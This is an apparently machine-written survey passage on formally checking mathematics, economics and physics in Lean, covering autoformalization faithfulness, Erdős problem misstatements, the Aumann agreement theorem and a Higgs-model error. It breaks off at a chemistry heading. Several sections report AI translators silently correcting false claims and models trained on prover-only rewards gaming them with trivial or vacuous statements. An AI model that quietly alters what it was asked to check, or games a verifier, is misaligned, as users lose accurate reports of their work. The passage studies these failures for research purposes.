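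They may also make the same mistakes as the translator. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A model that overlooks this writes `n - m` for an ordinary difference. If the same model translates the statement back, it will probably write "n minus m", and the two English versions will match despite the error. Using a different model for the back-translation helps somewhat. In the main case study of the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, Claude did much of the scaffolding and OpenAI's Codex translated the results back into prose. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text and probably make some of the same mistakes.

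### Comparing consequences

The best method in the table assumes that two statements have the same meaning if they imply, and are implied by, the same things. A model reads the English claim and writes up to 32 test claims, or probes, only some of which should follow from it. To target likely mistakes, a program first makes a copy of the claim with a known error, and the model looks for probes that distinguish the original from the copy. Another model translates the probes into Lean, which then tries for up to 30 seconds to derive each one from the candidate statement. Every unexpected result lowers the candidate's score. Candidates with high scores pass, those with low scores fail, and a person reviews the rest.

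In one test, the translation of a theorem about functions on closed intervals dropped the word "closed". A probe about the function 1/x on the interval from 0 to 1 without its endpoints, where the theorem fails, exposed the omission. Mohammad and Sheikh also used the scores to choose among four candidate translations, and when none of the four was good enough, they gave the translator a failed probe as a hint. This reduced the share of translations that changed the meaning from 19.4 to 10.3 per cent.

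However, the method's definition of a faithful translation is too loose. Mohammad and Sheikh call a translation faithful if it is provably equivalent to the versions that competent mathematicians would accept. But as Min and colleagues point out, any two true statements are provably equivalent if the proof may use everything in the library. Fermat's Last Theorem is then equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2, because one can prove each separately. By that definition, the trivial version of the extreme value theorem is a faithful translation of the real one. The method seems to work only because 30 seconds is usually too short to prove a probe from scratch, so the proof has to use the candidate. A stronger prover would remove some false alarms, as Mohammad and Sheikh expect, but it would also let more bad translations through.

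A stricter alternative compares a translation with a trusted formal version using only a few simple proof steps. According to Min and colleagues, a checker of this kind called BEq+ is right 98 per cent of the time when it declares two statements equivalent, but it recognizes only 48.3 per cent of equivalent pairs. They doubt that there is a perfect cut-off for which proof steps to allow. For example, the integral of 2x³ ln(x² + 1) from 0 to 1 equals ¼, so "this integral is positive" and "¼ is positive" differ only by a calculation, but most people would reject the second as a translation of the first.

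Mohammad and Sheikh also report a failure that looks worse than they suggest. The original claim was that a group homomorphism with trivial kernel is injective. In other words, if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same place. The translation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses, and this made the claim false. For example, the map that adds a pair of natural numbers sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Every probe still gave the expected result, so the method passed a false statement as a faithful translation of a true one. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a difference in convention. They are right, though, to recommend the method for deciding what experts should look at first, not for replacing them.

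### Saying where the mistake is

Knowing only that a Lean statement is unfaithful is of limited help in fixing it. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces FaithAlign, a benchmark that tests whether a model can locate each mistake. It has 460 pairs of English and Lean statements, with the relevant definitions and background. Four experts spent about eight person-months linking phrases in the English to pieces of the Lean code and marking each of the 4,982 links as faithful or not. A quarter of the links involve the background material.

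In one example, a linear algebra textbook defines F early on as either the real or the complex numbers, but ProofNet's Lean version of a later exercise covers only the complex numbers. Nobody could spot this error from the exercise alone, and it got into ProofNet even though experts curated the benchmark.

GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models at finding defects, was 93.1 per cent accurate at judging whether an item was faithful, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items. But it found every defect in only 34.3 per cent of the defective items, and in only 4.5 per cent of those with two or more defects. In most items with two defects it found exactly one, so it may have tended to stop after the first. Repetition didn't help much either. On average, a model missed nearly two thirds of the defects in all three of its attempts. Some of these failures reflect the strict scoring, since a model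 gets no credit for a defect if it groups several phrases together and matches them to the wrong link. Still, a person who fixes only what the model reports will often leave a statement wrong.

In a companion set of 146 items, Feng and colleagues withheld the background. For 85 of them, it was then impossible to tell whether the Lean code was a correct translation, because the English had two reasonable readings and the code matched only one. GPT-6 Astra recognized this 28.2 per cent of the time. It nearly always judged correctly once the reading was spelled out, so its errors came from assuming one reading rather than from misunderstanding the mathematics. This matters for any claim that comes without such background, which includes most claims outside mathematics.

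### A wrong claim has to stay wrong

If the purpose of formalization is to find out whether an argument is right, the translator must not correct the argument's mistakes. For example, a faithful Lean version of "if a is greater than b, and b is greater than c, then c is greater than a" is false, and a prover can refute it. A translator trying to be helpful might change the conclusion to "a is greater than c". Lean would then accept a proof, and the user would conclude that the original argument was sound.

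*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent correction and measures it without human translations. GPT-5.2 made a subtly wrong copy of each of 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems, and a panel of three models judged 97.8 per cent of the copies to be wrong as intended. Eight AI systems translated the original steps and the altered copies into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute every translation. If the prover proved the translation of a wrong copy, the translator had almost certainly changed the copy's meaning.

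All four specialized autoformalizers tested did this often. One step assumed 3ˣ = 5 and had a wrong conclusion because 45 had been changed to 51. The autoformalizer Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem became vacuous and the wrong conclusion could be proved. Kimina properly declared x to be a real number when it translated the original, correct step. Goedel, the best of the four at translating correct steps, also repaired the most errors on the three harder sets of problems.

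General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer silent corrections. Cornish and colleagues suspect that specialized training causes the problem, because it rewards translations that a prover can prove. That is plausible, but the general-purpose models are also far larger, so the difference could be due to size. The test also doesn't check whether a translation preserves the content of a step. A translator that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every wrong one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

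An AI can also silently repair an argument when it formalizes the proof. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that Lean treats any two proofs of a statement as interchangeable. For example, Euclid shows that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides by supposing that one side is longer and deriving a contradiction. An AI can prove the same theorem by flipping the triangle over onto itself, which is valid but doesn't show whether Euclid's reasoning works. When Mao and colleagues made an AI system follow Euclid sentence by sentence through the first three books of the *Elements*, they found at least 52 gaps, including two mistaken references in the translated text. This kind of formalization is needed to check an argument as well as its conclusion.

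### The wrong Erdős problem

The best-documented cases of AI systems proving something other than what was meant come from the Erdős problems. In November 2025 the AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version of problem 124, which had officially been open for almost 30 years. In the Lean community's discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Buzzard asked for someone to confirm that the statement was correct. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, replied that Erdős had published two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. The solution was short enough for a mathematics competition. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem when he repeated it in 1997. The Lean statement also contained an extra premise by mistake, according to *Formal Conjectures*, but the proof did not use it.

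The website's wording of problem 728 allowed a trivial solution. It asked, roughly, whether there are whole numbers a, b and n such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, where a and b are each larger than some fraction ε of n, and a + b exceeds n by more than C log n. It set no upper limit on a + b, so if ε is below 1, one can take a = b = n for a large n, which makes the two products equal. The corrected version requires a small ε and keeps a + b below n + C′ log n, for any C′ greater than C. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a user announced a proof from Aristotle on 4 January 2026, while the intended reading was still unclear. Two days later, Aristotle produced a formal proof of a clarified version, working from a response by GPT-5.2 Pro. Problem 728 became the first Erdős problem that AI had recognizably solved on its own with no earlier solution found in the literature.

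A single symbol can change a statement's meaning. Problem 918 asks whether every subgraph of a certain size in an enormous infinite graph can have chromatic number ℵ₀, which means that giving connected points different colours takes infinitely many colours, but only the smallest infinite number of them. One of Erdős's papers has "at most ℵ₀", but a later one omits "at most". Without those words the answer is trivially no, because one can pick a subgraph with no connections, which needs only one colour. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a draft formalization that had copied the later wording, even though the draft used a stricter notion of subgraph.

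By late 2026 the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* had fixed 291 incorrect statements. Of these, 252 were mistranslations of a clear source, usually because the translation misrepresented the text or overlooked how Lean defines something. The other 39 came from unstated conventions or errors in the source. A separate audit of 100 human-reviewed statements found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven of these were about as hard as the intended problem or harder, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended, so a prover could get credit without solving the intended problem.

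AI provers are useful for finding such mistakes. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove every statement in the collection, and people who inspect its successes mostly find faulty statements. A surprisingly easy proof of an open problem is therefore a reason to reread the statement. Once a statement has been corrected, others can safely try to prove it. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations used the collection's existing statement, with changes only to notation and other technical details.

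### What happens when AI trains on the check alone

*FormaRL* (2025) reports that training an autoformalizer worked when the reward required both that Lean accept the output and that another model judge it to agree with the source. When the reward depended only on Lean's acceptance, which can be checked without human labels, the model soon produced the same simple statement for every problem. When it depended only on agreement with the source, the model copied the English text into its answer. *ReForm* (2025) uses a similar double condition and also rewards the model for accurate criticism of its own drafts.

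Rewarding proofs causes the same problem, because trivial and vacuous statements are the easiest to prove. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), for example, a model learned to write programs that a verifier checked against a formal specification. For one task, the specification required only a non-negative answer, so a program that always returned the same number passed. The model's outputs quickly became short and repetitive. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for a specification that is always true. Otherwise, an empty specification that passes would score better than a meaningful one that fails.

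A pipeline can have this problem without any training. If it drafts ten translations of a difficult claim and keeps whichever one it can prove, it will tend to keep the weakest. Choosing the translation before searching for a proof avoids this.

Adding an AI judge to the reward discourages trivial statements, but a model could then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *FormaRL* checked for this by comparing the judge's verdicts with manual review. The judge did not approve significantly more of the trained model's statements than human reviewers did, so there was no sign that the model had learned to exploit it.

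## What has checking economic theory in Lean found?

Economic theorists already work with definitions, assumptions and theorems. A paper on auctions might specify what the bidders know and want, fix the rules, and prove that everyone does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. That paper already contains the model that someone formalizing a loose claim about rent caps would have to build first. *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds that small changes in the assumptions can make an economic theorem false, which is a good reason to write them all down.

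Researchers tried formalizing economic theory long before language models could help. *An economist's guide to mechanized reasoning: My computer just proved 84 impossibility theorems* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2012) introduced economists to the idea. Its topics included Arrow's theorem that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Other researchers formalized parts of auction design, game theory and fair division, but each project covered only a few results because the proofs took so much specialist labour.

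In 2026 AI agents began to formalize whole economics papers, for roughly a thousand dollars per paper. They have found small errors and unstated assumptions but have not overturned any major result. The finding that got the most attention, a supposed gap in Robert Aumann's theorem about disagreement, was not really a gap.

### Formalizing papers with an AI agent

*EconCSLib* (Garg 2026) describes the largest of these projects. By July 2026, Nikhil Garg of Cornell Tech had formalized 20 papers fully and four partly. The code was 986,391 lines long, and he had written none of it. Fourteen of the 20 are his own papers, with various co-authors. The other six are well known in the field and include David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's 1962 paper on college admissions and stable marriages.

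Garg gives a paper to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent lists the paper's definitions and theorems, translates them into Lean, and tries to prove the theorems, following the published proofs where it can. It collects the translated statements in one short file, so a person checking the translation can ignore everything else. Lemmas that other papers are likely to need go into a shared library, so Gale and Shapley's paper needs only 388 lines of its own. A paper on surge pricing for drivers takes 142,948 lines, largely because it uses continuous probability, which is harder to handle in Lean than discrete mathematics.

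The agent can now work overnight without help, but it needed a lot of steering at first. Between late April and early June 2026, Garg sent it more than 2,000 prompts. Many were just instructions to keep going, while others corrected its reading of a paper. Sometimes it assumed an intermediate step that it was supposed to prove. It also got stuck trying to prove claims for every case when they were meant to hold only "up to measure zero", allowing exceptions with a total probability of zero. In the surge-pricing paper, it wrote long proofs to handle a possible division by zero that the paper's assumptions already excluded.

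The first 13 papers, plus about five in progress, used 22.8 billion tokens. At OpenAI's list prices, this would have cost $16,416, or about $900 per paper if the unfinished ones count in full. Nearly 97 per cent of the tokens were cached input, which is text the model has already processed and for which OpenAI charges less. Garg instead used a $200-a-month subscription that OpenAI gave him, and each paper took about a week's quota.

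### What kinds of error turned up

Garg reports no fatal mistakes in any of the papers. He did find minor bugs, unstated assumptions, and incorrect proofs of true theorems. The agent found new proofs for those theorems.

A paper on rating systems contains a typical unstated assumption. In its model, a platform scores a product by combining its ratings with a prior guess about its quality. Each rating is positive with probability q. According to one theorem, giving the prior guess more weight strictly reduces the variance of the score, which is a measure of how much luck affects it. But if q is 0 or 1, every rating is the same, so the variance is already zero and can't fall. The theorem therefore needs the premise 0 < q < 1. This premise is explicit in Garg's Lean version and only implicit in the paper, though the omission is unlikely to mislead anyone.

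The other errors are of similar size. In a paper on recommendation systems, a numerical bound seems to be missing a factor of 2, but the corrected bound is still good enough for the paper's main result. A 2004 paper on fair division describes how to cut an interval into pieces that nobody values above some limit. Its procedure chooses the minimum endpoint that satisfies the limit, but the argument needs the maximum. Taken literally, the procedure might never advance. In a paper on demographic prediction, one step was too vague for the agent to follow directly, so the agent proved the same theorem another way.

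Sometimes the formal theorem differs slightly from the one in the paper. The library lists a 2001 paper on auctions as fully formalized, but one of the formal theorems follows the wording of a later journal version, which covers only a class of auctions called monotone. The listing therefore does not mean that Lean has checked the broader wording in the original.

These results are weak evidence of how common errors are in economics. Most of the papers are Garg's own, the others are widely studied classics, and all come from a mathematical field on the border with computer science. Less scrutinized papers might contain more errors.

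The results raise a practical question about what to do with minor errors once they are easy to find. Garg isn't sure whether an author should publish a correction for every skipped step or missing condition, or whether it is reasonable to email other people about theirs. If everyone did, he expects the field would be overwhelmed with corrections. He can also imagine every paper submitted to a conference coming with an AI-generated Lean proof in the near future, perhaps as soon as 2027. That might be a better solution, since authors could fix such problems before publication.

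### People have checked ten of 865 translations

The 24 papers contain 865 definitions and theorems for people to compare with their Lean versions. By July a person had reviewed ten, all in the paper on rating systems, and could not decide whether two of them matched. For the rest, Garg relied on AI judges. The judges ran on Codex, as did the agent that wrote the translations, so they may miss the same errors.

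This weakens the finding that there were no fatal mistakes, because the agent may have silently corrected some theorems while translating them. It reported some corrections, such as the missing factor of 2, but nobody knows how many it didn't report.

Garg could not confidently assess one of the Lean definitions from the rating paper, although he is one of the paper's authors. The definition is of Thompson sampling, a method for deciding which product to show a customer. The platform draws a plausible quality for each product from its current beliefs and shows the product with the highest draw. With shorter names and a few technical conditions left out, the definition is:

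```lean
def ThompsonSampling (belief : PMF (V → ℝ)) (policy : PMF V) : Prop :=
  ∃ best : (V → ℝ) → V,
    (∀ q v, q v ≤ q (best q)) ∧
    policy = belief.bind (fun q => PMF.pure (best q))
```

Here V is the set of products, and q assigns a quality to each. A platform meets the definition if its policy is to draw q from its beliefs and apply a rule, `best`, that always picks a product of the highest quality.

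This definition is roughly right but narrower than the usual method. In Mathlib, a `PMF` is a distribution over a finite or countable set of values. When ratings are either positive or negative, Thompson sampling usually draws from a beta distribution, which is continuous, so the definition doesn't cover the standard case. It also doesn't allow the platform to break ties at random, because `best` always returns the same product for the same qualities. These limits matter little, since the paper's two main theorems are about the bias and variance of scores and don't involve Thompson sampling.

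The human reviewer was unsure about two statements. One is that a certain function is convex, but it uses the library's own definition of convexity, `JensenConvex`, so the reviewer would have to check that definition too. Garg calls the library "AI Slop" in one respect, because its code is bloated and messy even though Lean has verified it.

Clear labels can help readers who can't check the code themselves. *formal-mathfin*, a Lean library of mathematical finance, records 804 results and labels 19 of them as proving less than the results they are named after.

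### A library that people curate

Bei and colleagues independently built a second library, also called EconCSLib, at about the same time. (Garg has since renamed his *AppliedModelingLib*.) They started from the basic concepts of the field rather than from individual papers. Someone who knows both Lean and economics writes the main definitions and statements, and AI helps with the proofs. Their library is much smaller than Garg's, with just over 40,000 lines and 1,300 theorems and lemmas. It includes Arrow's theorem, Gale and Shapley's matching algorithm, and Roger Myerson's auction for maximizing a seller's revenue.

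Bei and colleagues keep their definitions minimal and add assumptions only to the theorems that need them. For example, their definition of a strategic game contains only the players' strategies and payoffs. If a theorem requires the number of strategies to be finite, that assumption appears in the theorem's statement. This makes it easier to find than the assumption of positive mass, which is hidden in the definition of `Particle`.

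Researchers checking economic theory in Lean found AI tools very effective at writing routine proofs and at repairing existing proofs after a definition changed. The tools were less reliable at choosing definitions, and sometimes wrote statements that did not capture the intended economic object.

The library also includes formal statements of open problems. One asks whether it is always possible to divide a set of indivisible goods so that nobody would envy anyone else's share, no matter which single item was removed from it. When Bei and colleagues wrote, the answer was known to be yes for up to three people but was open for four or more. Their statement requires at least one person. Otherwise, an AI could answer no by pointing out that if there are no people, nobody can receive the goods. AI provers found trivial answers of this kind for some of the Erdős problems.

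Garg describes the two projects as opposite ends of a trade-off between speed and human curation, and hopes to use the other library's definitions in his own. That seems sensible, because if many papers share one definition of an auction, an expert only has to check it once.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same beliefs cannot "agree to disagree". *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) illustrates this with two scientists who agree on the possible states of the world and on how likely each one is. They then run different experiments, and their results may lead them to assign different probabilities to some event. The theorem implies that if these probabilities become common knowledge, they must be equal.

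The model has a set of states, exactly one of which is the true state. An event is a set of states. Each person has a partition, which divides the states into groups called cells, and learns only which cell contains the true state. Before that, each person has a prior, which assigns a probability to every state. Aumann assumes that both people have the same prior. Once they learn their cell, they rule out the states outside it and scale up the probabilities of the rest to get their posterior.

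A person knows an event if the event contains every state in their cell. An event is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on forever. Instead of checking infinitely many levels, we only need to find a set C that contains the true state, lies inside the event, and contains all of any cell it overlaps, in either partition. Whenever the true state is in C, both people know that it is, so both know that both know it, and so on at every level.

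Suppose there are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and the event E is {1, 4}. Agent 1 learns whether the true state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}. Agent 2 learns nothing, so all four states are in a single cell. Agent 1 gives E a probability of ½ in either cell, because each contains one state in E and one outside it. Agent 2 also gives E a probability of ½. Agent 2 doesn't know which cell agent 1 has observed, but knows agent 1's posterior because it is ½ in both. Here C is the set of all four states. Both posteriors are common knowledge, and they are equal, as the theorem requires.

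Common knowledge of posteriors is a much stronger condition than each agent knowing the other's posterior. Suppose instead that the true state is 1 and agent 2 learns whether the state is 4. Agent 2 rules out 4 and gives E a probability of ⅓, while agent 1 still gives it ½. Agent 1 knows agent 2's probability because agent 1 has narrowed the state down to 1 or 2, and agent 2 would say ⅓ in both. Agent 2 knows agent 1's probability because agent 1 says ½ in every state. So they knowingly disagree, even though they have the same prior.

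This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the disagreement isn't common knowledge. As far as agent 2 knows, the true state could be state 3. In that case agent 1 could not rule out state 4, in which agent 2 would be certain of E. So agent 2 doesn't know that agent 1 knows agent 2's posterior. An autoformalizer that translated "common knowledge" as "both know" would therefore produce a false statement.

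The proof is short. Write P for the common prior, and let C be the smallest set that contains the true state and doesn't cut through anyone's cell. Since the posteriors are common knowledge, agent 1 gives E the same probability, q₁, in every cell D that agent 1 has inside C. By the definition of a posterior,

P(E ∩ D) = q₁ × P(D),

where E ∩ D is the set of states in both E and D. These cells don't overlap, and together they make up C. Adding the equations for all of them gives

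P(E ∩ C) = q₁ × P(C).

If C has positive probability, dividing by P(C) shows that q₁ equals P(E | C), the probability of E given C. The same argument with agent 2's cells shows that q₂ also equals P(E | C), so q₁ = q₂. The argument works because P(E | C) is an average of the probabilities of E in each agent's cells, and when those probabilities are all the same, the average equals them.

Without a common prior, the theorem fails. If agent 2 again learns nothing, but has a prior of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 for the four states, then agent 2 gives E a probability of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Agent 1, who still considers the four states equally likely, gives E a probability of ½ whichever cell contains the true state. Both numbers are common knowledge, and neither agent has made a mistake. They can explain their priors to each other without giving either one a reason to change.

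### Did Aumann leave something unproved?

Scott Kominers, an economist at Harvard Business School, formalized the theorem in 2026 with the AI company Axiom Math. They used the company's system AxiomProver, which handles both the translation into Lean and the proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). The package page for *AgreeToDisagree* (2026) dates the Lean code's release to 27 May.

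The repository, Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree*, contains the team's inputs to AxiomProver, its outputs, and a version of the proof that people cleaned up by hand. It also covers a variant of the theorem that replaces knowledge of an event with p-belief, which means assigning the event a probability of at least p. People's posteriors can then differ, but the largest possible difference shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. The accompanying paper's subtitle describes the exercise as "assumption accounting".

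The news reports made stronger claims. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years*, wrote that Axiom's system had flagged "an assumption Aumann stated but never actually proved". An apparently earlier version of the Fortune article said more bluntly that "Aumann never proved it". The updated article still says that nobody had mathematically proved the theorem before Axiom did.

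This is wrong because the common prior is a premise, which Aumann didn't have to prove. He proved that people who share a prior can't agree to disagree. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, probably few people doubted the result before a computer checked it.

Kominers's own comments in the article are easier to defend. He told Lichtenberg that the proof "was implicitly relying on more than people realized", and informal statements of the theorem do leave out details that people have to settle in Lean. One is what someone should believe after observing a cell to which their prior gave zero probability. The usual formula divides by the probability of the cell, and in Lean, dividing by zero gives zero. A formalizer who simply copied the formula would therefore create a person who gives every event a probability of zero, including the one they just observed, and the theorem would still compile.

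Garg's experience contradicts a saying from the Lean community, quoted by Axiom's founder Carina Hong, that whenever a proof cannot be formalized, the proof is wrong. For example, he could only partly formalize a 2002 paper on auctions. The agent checked the paper's results about bidding and found no error. It could not formalize the claims about how hard it is for a computer to find the best allocation, because Lean's libraries did not yet contain the necessary theory.

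According to Lichtenberg, the Aumann formalization is the first public result of EconLib, a library of economic theory that Axiom is building and Kominers co-leads. The plan is to do for economics what Mathlib has done for mathematics, with contributions from outside economists. In June the company said it would release the library soon. Kominers hopes the library will also clarify the models used in antitrust cases, although the main disputes in those cases are about other things.

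### Is the weaker premise new?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson heard a talk about the formalization at a Paris workshop for the fiftieth anniversary of Aumann's agreement theorem. In the comments on his blog post *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, he asked what the formalization had taught anyone. He pointed out that economists have known for half a century that the theorem needs a common prior and that people with different priors can agree to disagree.

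A reader, Michael Frank Martin, replied that the common prior assumption is stronger than necessary. According to him, the Lean version shows that the two people's priors need to agree only on the probability of E given C.

He is right about the logic. If the two agents have different priors, P₁ and P₂, the proof above still gives q₁ = P₁(E | C) and q₂ = P₂(E | C), so the posteriors are equal exactly when these two probabilities are. In the four-state example, suppose agent 2's prior is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. It differs from agent 1's in every state but still gives E a probability of 0.1 + 0.4 = ½, so the two agents agree.

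But the weaker premise is equivalent to the conclusion. When the posteriors are common knowledge, they always equal P₁(E | C) and P₂(E | C), so assuming that these are equal is the same as assuming that the people agree. The common prior is a more useful premise because an economist can assume it without knowing which event people will discuss or what they will learn, and it then implies agreement about every event.

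Looking for something weaker than a common prior wasn't new either. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, cite earlier attempts by Bonanno and Nehring in 1999 and Hellman in 2013. Their paper, which first appeared in the same month as Axiom's code and does not use a proof assistant, offers a more informative replacement. Roughly, two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. This condition doesn't mention E, so it doesn't just restate the conclusion. It also requires much less than a common prior over the whole set of states.

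Yang and Brandenburger also show that the meaning of "know" matters. Suppose there are four possible states, a, b, c and d. Alice and Bob both start certain that the true state is d, but it is b. Alice learns that it is b or c and becomes certain that it is b. Bob learns only that it is not d and becomes certain that it is c. Their shared prior gave b and c zero probability, so it doesn't favor either conclusion. If knowing something means assigning it a probability of 1, it is common knowledge that Alice gives b a probability of 1 and Bob gives it 0.

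In Aumann's sense, however, Bob doesn't know what Alice thinks. His information doesn't rule out state a, in which she would be certain of d, even though he assigns that state zero probability. So the theorem holds in Aumann's sense of "know" but fails in the looser sense. Yang and Brandenburger restore it in the looser sense by adding premises, including one that people's information must already reflect anything they are certain of. Formalizing the theorem requires choosing between the two senses, though a careful theorist can make the same choice on paper.

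Whether people share a prior is a separate question, and it is surprisingly hard to answer by asking them what they believe. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, notes that virtually all of game theory and information economics assumes a common prior. He considers finite models in which people have different priors but give positive probability to the same states. He proves that for any such model and any number N, there is a model with a common prior in which people have the same beliefs as in the original, the same beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on up to level N. This applies to the agents who say ½ and 0.8. A model with a common prior could reproduce their answers to a million levels of questions about what each knows about the other, and we would need the full infinite sequence to tell that their priors differ.

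## What has checking theoretical physics and chemistry in Lean found?

One of the first physics research papers that anyone tried to formalize had a false main theorem. *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, 2006) gave a test for whether a popular extension of the Standard Model of particle physics is mathematically viable, and it became a standard reference. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) showed that the test can give the wrong answer. Garg found no fatal mistakes in the economics papers he formalized.

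He was trying to add standard results to Physlib, the largest physics library in Lean, not to find an error. He chose this paper because it was mathematical enough to be easy to formalize and seemed likely to be correct. He didn't use AI extensively, and people wrote and checked all the formal statements, so the discrepancy can't be an AI mistranslation.

### A condition that holds in every direction and still fails

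The Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, has one Higgs field, which gives other particles their mass. The two-Higgs-doublet model adds another. A formula called the potential, V, gives the energy stored in the two fields for any values they take. The potential is stable if it is bounded from below, meaning that V never falls below some fixed number c, whatever the fields' values. Otherwise the fields could keep releasing energy without reaching a lowest state.

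The general potential has 14 parameters, but it can be written compactly. Let K₀ be the overall size of the two fields, which is zero or positive, and let **k** be a vector of length at most 1 that describes how they relate to each other. Then

V = K₀ J₂(**k**) + K₀² J₄(**k**),

where J₂ comes from the terms that are quadratic in the fields and J₄ from those of fourth order. The 2006 paper claimed that V is stable exactly when every **k** satisfies one of two conditions: either J₄(**k**) is positive, or J₄(**k**) is zero and J₂(**k**) is not negative.

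This guarantees a lower bound on V for each fixed **k**, but stability requires a single lower bound for all **k**. For a fixed **k**, if J₄ is positive, the K₀² term eventually dominates as K₀ grows, and V rises. If J₄ is zero, V equals K₀ J₂, which is negative only if J₂ is negative. Because there are infinitely many **k**, their separate lower bounds could decrease without limit.

Tooby-Smith's counterexample is a potential with J₂(**k**) = k₂ and J₄(**k**) = (1 − k₁)², where k₁ and k₂ are the first two components of **k**. It passes the 2006 test. J₄ is never negative and is zero only when k₁ = 1. Since **k** has length at most 1, k₂ must then be 0, so J₂ is 0 as well.

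The potential is unstable because V has no lower bound. For any **k** with k₂ negative, the lowest value V reaches is −J₂²/(4J₄), which here equals −k₂²/(4(1 − k₁)²). This minimum is −1 for k₁ = 0.6 and k₂ = −0.8, −2.25 for 0.8 and −0.6, and −12.25 for 0.96 and −0.28. It decreases without limit as **k** moves around the circle towards k₁ = 1, even though V is exactly zero at k₁ = 1.

The correct condition, which Tooby-Smith proved in Lean, is that there is a number c ≥ 0 such that every **k** satisfies

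J₄(**k**) ≥ 0 and, if J₂(**k**) < 0, then J₂(**k**)² ≤ 4c J₄(**k**).

The last inequality ensures that no floor is lower than −c, but in the counterexample no c is large enough. The original mistake was to swap two quantifiers, which also made the extreme value theorem trivial in the earlier example. "For every **k** there is a floor" is weaker than "there is a floor that works for every **k**".

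A claim that is hard to prove may still be true, so Tooby-Smith also proved in Lean that his potential passes the 2006 test and is unstable.

### Why the error did little damage

The error matters only in the marginal case, when J₄ and J₂ are both zero for the same **k** and J₂ is never negative where J₄ is zero. Such potentials lie on the boundary between stable and unstable ones, so a model has one only if its parameters take very particular values. Many physicists assess stability from the fourth-order terms alone, and the error doesn't affect their conclusions. Tooby-Smith also doesn't expect the error to have much effect on the paper's other results, which concern how the Higgs fields give particles mass.

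Maniatis and colleagues have since revised their paper to add the missing inequality for the marginal case, and they thanked Tooby-Smith for pointing it out. The journal published a *Correction* (2026) in July, less than three months after receiving it.

Tooby-Smith asks how many other physics papers would fail the same check. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but he chose this paper because he expected it to be correct, which makes the error more worrying. It may have gone unnoticed for 20 years because so little depended on it. If so, formalization could find many more errors in physics without overturning many conclusions.

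He believes this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has exposed in a research-level physics paper, but there is at least one earlier candidate. In *Errors discovered as a result of formalization*, Paulson (2020) reported that one of his postdocs had found a significant error in "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies", a paper with nearly a thousand citations. Paulson also linked to a formalization in the proof assistant Isabelle.

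### Checking the repair of a broken proof

People found the error in the proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma by reading it, and Lean checked the repair. The lemma is about testing quantum states. Suppose a laboratory receives n systems and tests whether they are in a state ρ. It might reject systems that are in that state or accept systems that aren't. If the laboratory tolerates a small fixed probability of wrongly rejecting the systems, the probability of wrongly accepting them shrinks exponentially as n grows.

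In the ordinary lemma, the alternative is n independent copies of another known state, σ. The rate of shrinkage is then the relative entropy D(ρ‖σ), a measure of how easy it is to tell the two states apart. The generalized lemma gives the rate when the alternative can be any state in a large set, such as all states without entanglement, and the n systems may be correlated.

In 2023, researchers found a gap in a 2010 proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, which left several results about converting one form of entanglement into another unproven. New proofs followed, and Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025), in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, formalized one by Hayashi and Yamasaki. They found the argument sound apart from some minor omissions.

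Two of these arose because relative entropy can be infinite. One step subtracted one relative entropy from another as if both were finite, but ∞ − ∞ has no agreed value. Another step started with an arbitrary sequence of states and repeatedly shrank a gap by a fixed proportion. This doesn't work if the gap starts out infinite, so the proof must first find a sequence for which it is finite. Both problems were easy to fix.

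Meiburg and colleagues noticed them only because of how they had defined relative entropy. If they had used zero in place of infinity, much as Lean returns zero for division by zero, the proof would have been easier to write. But the theorem would have meant something different, and they would have missed the mistake in the subtraction.

In October 2025 the Lean proof still assumed a few standard facts, including the data processing inequality. By this inequality, processing two states in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. The underlying library, *Quantum Information in Lean* (Meiburg, 2024), grew from about 15,000 lines in October 2025 to 38,000 in May 2026, and is now part of Physlib. Yamasaki, who co-wrote the proof that the team formalized, later co-wrote *Lean-Quantum* (2026), an AI-assisted library inspired by the Stein's lemma project.

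### Chemistry

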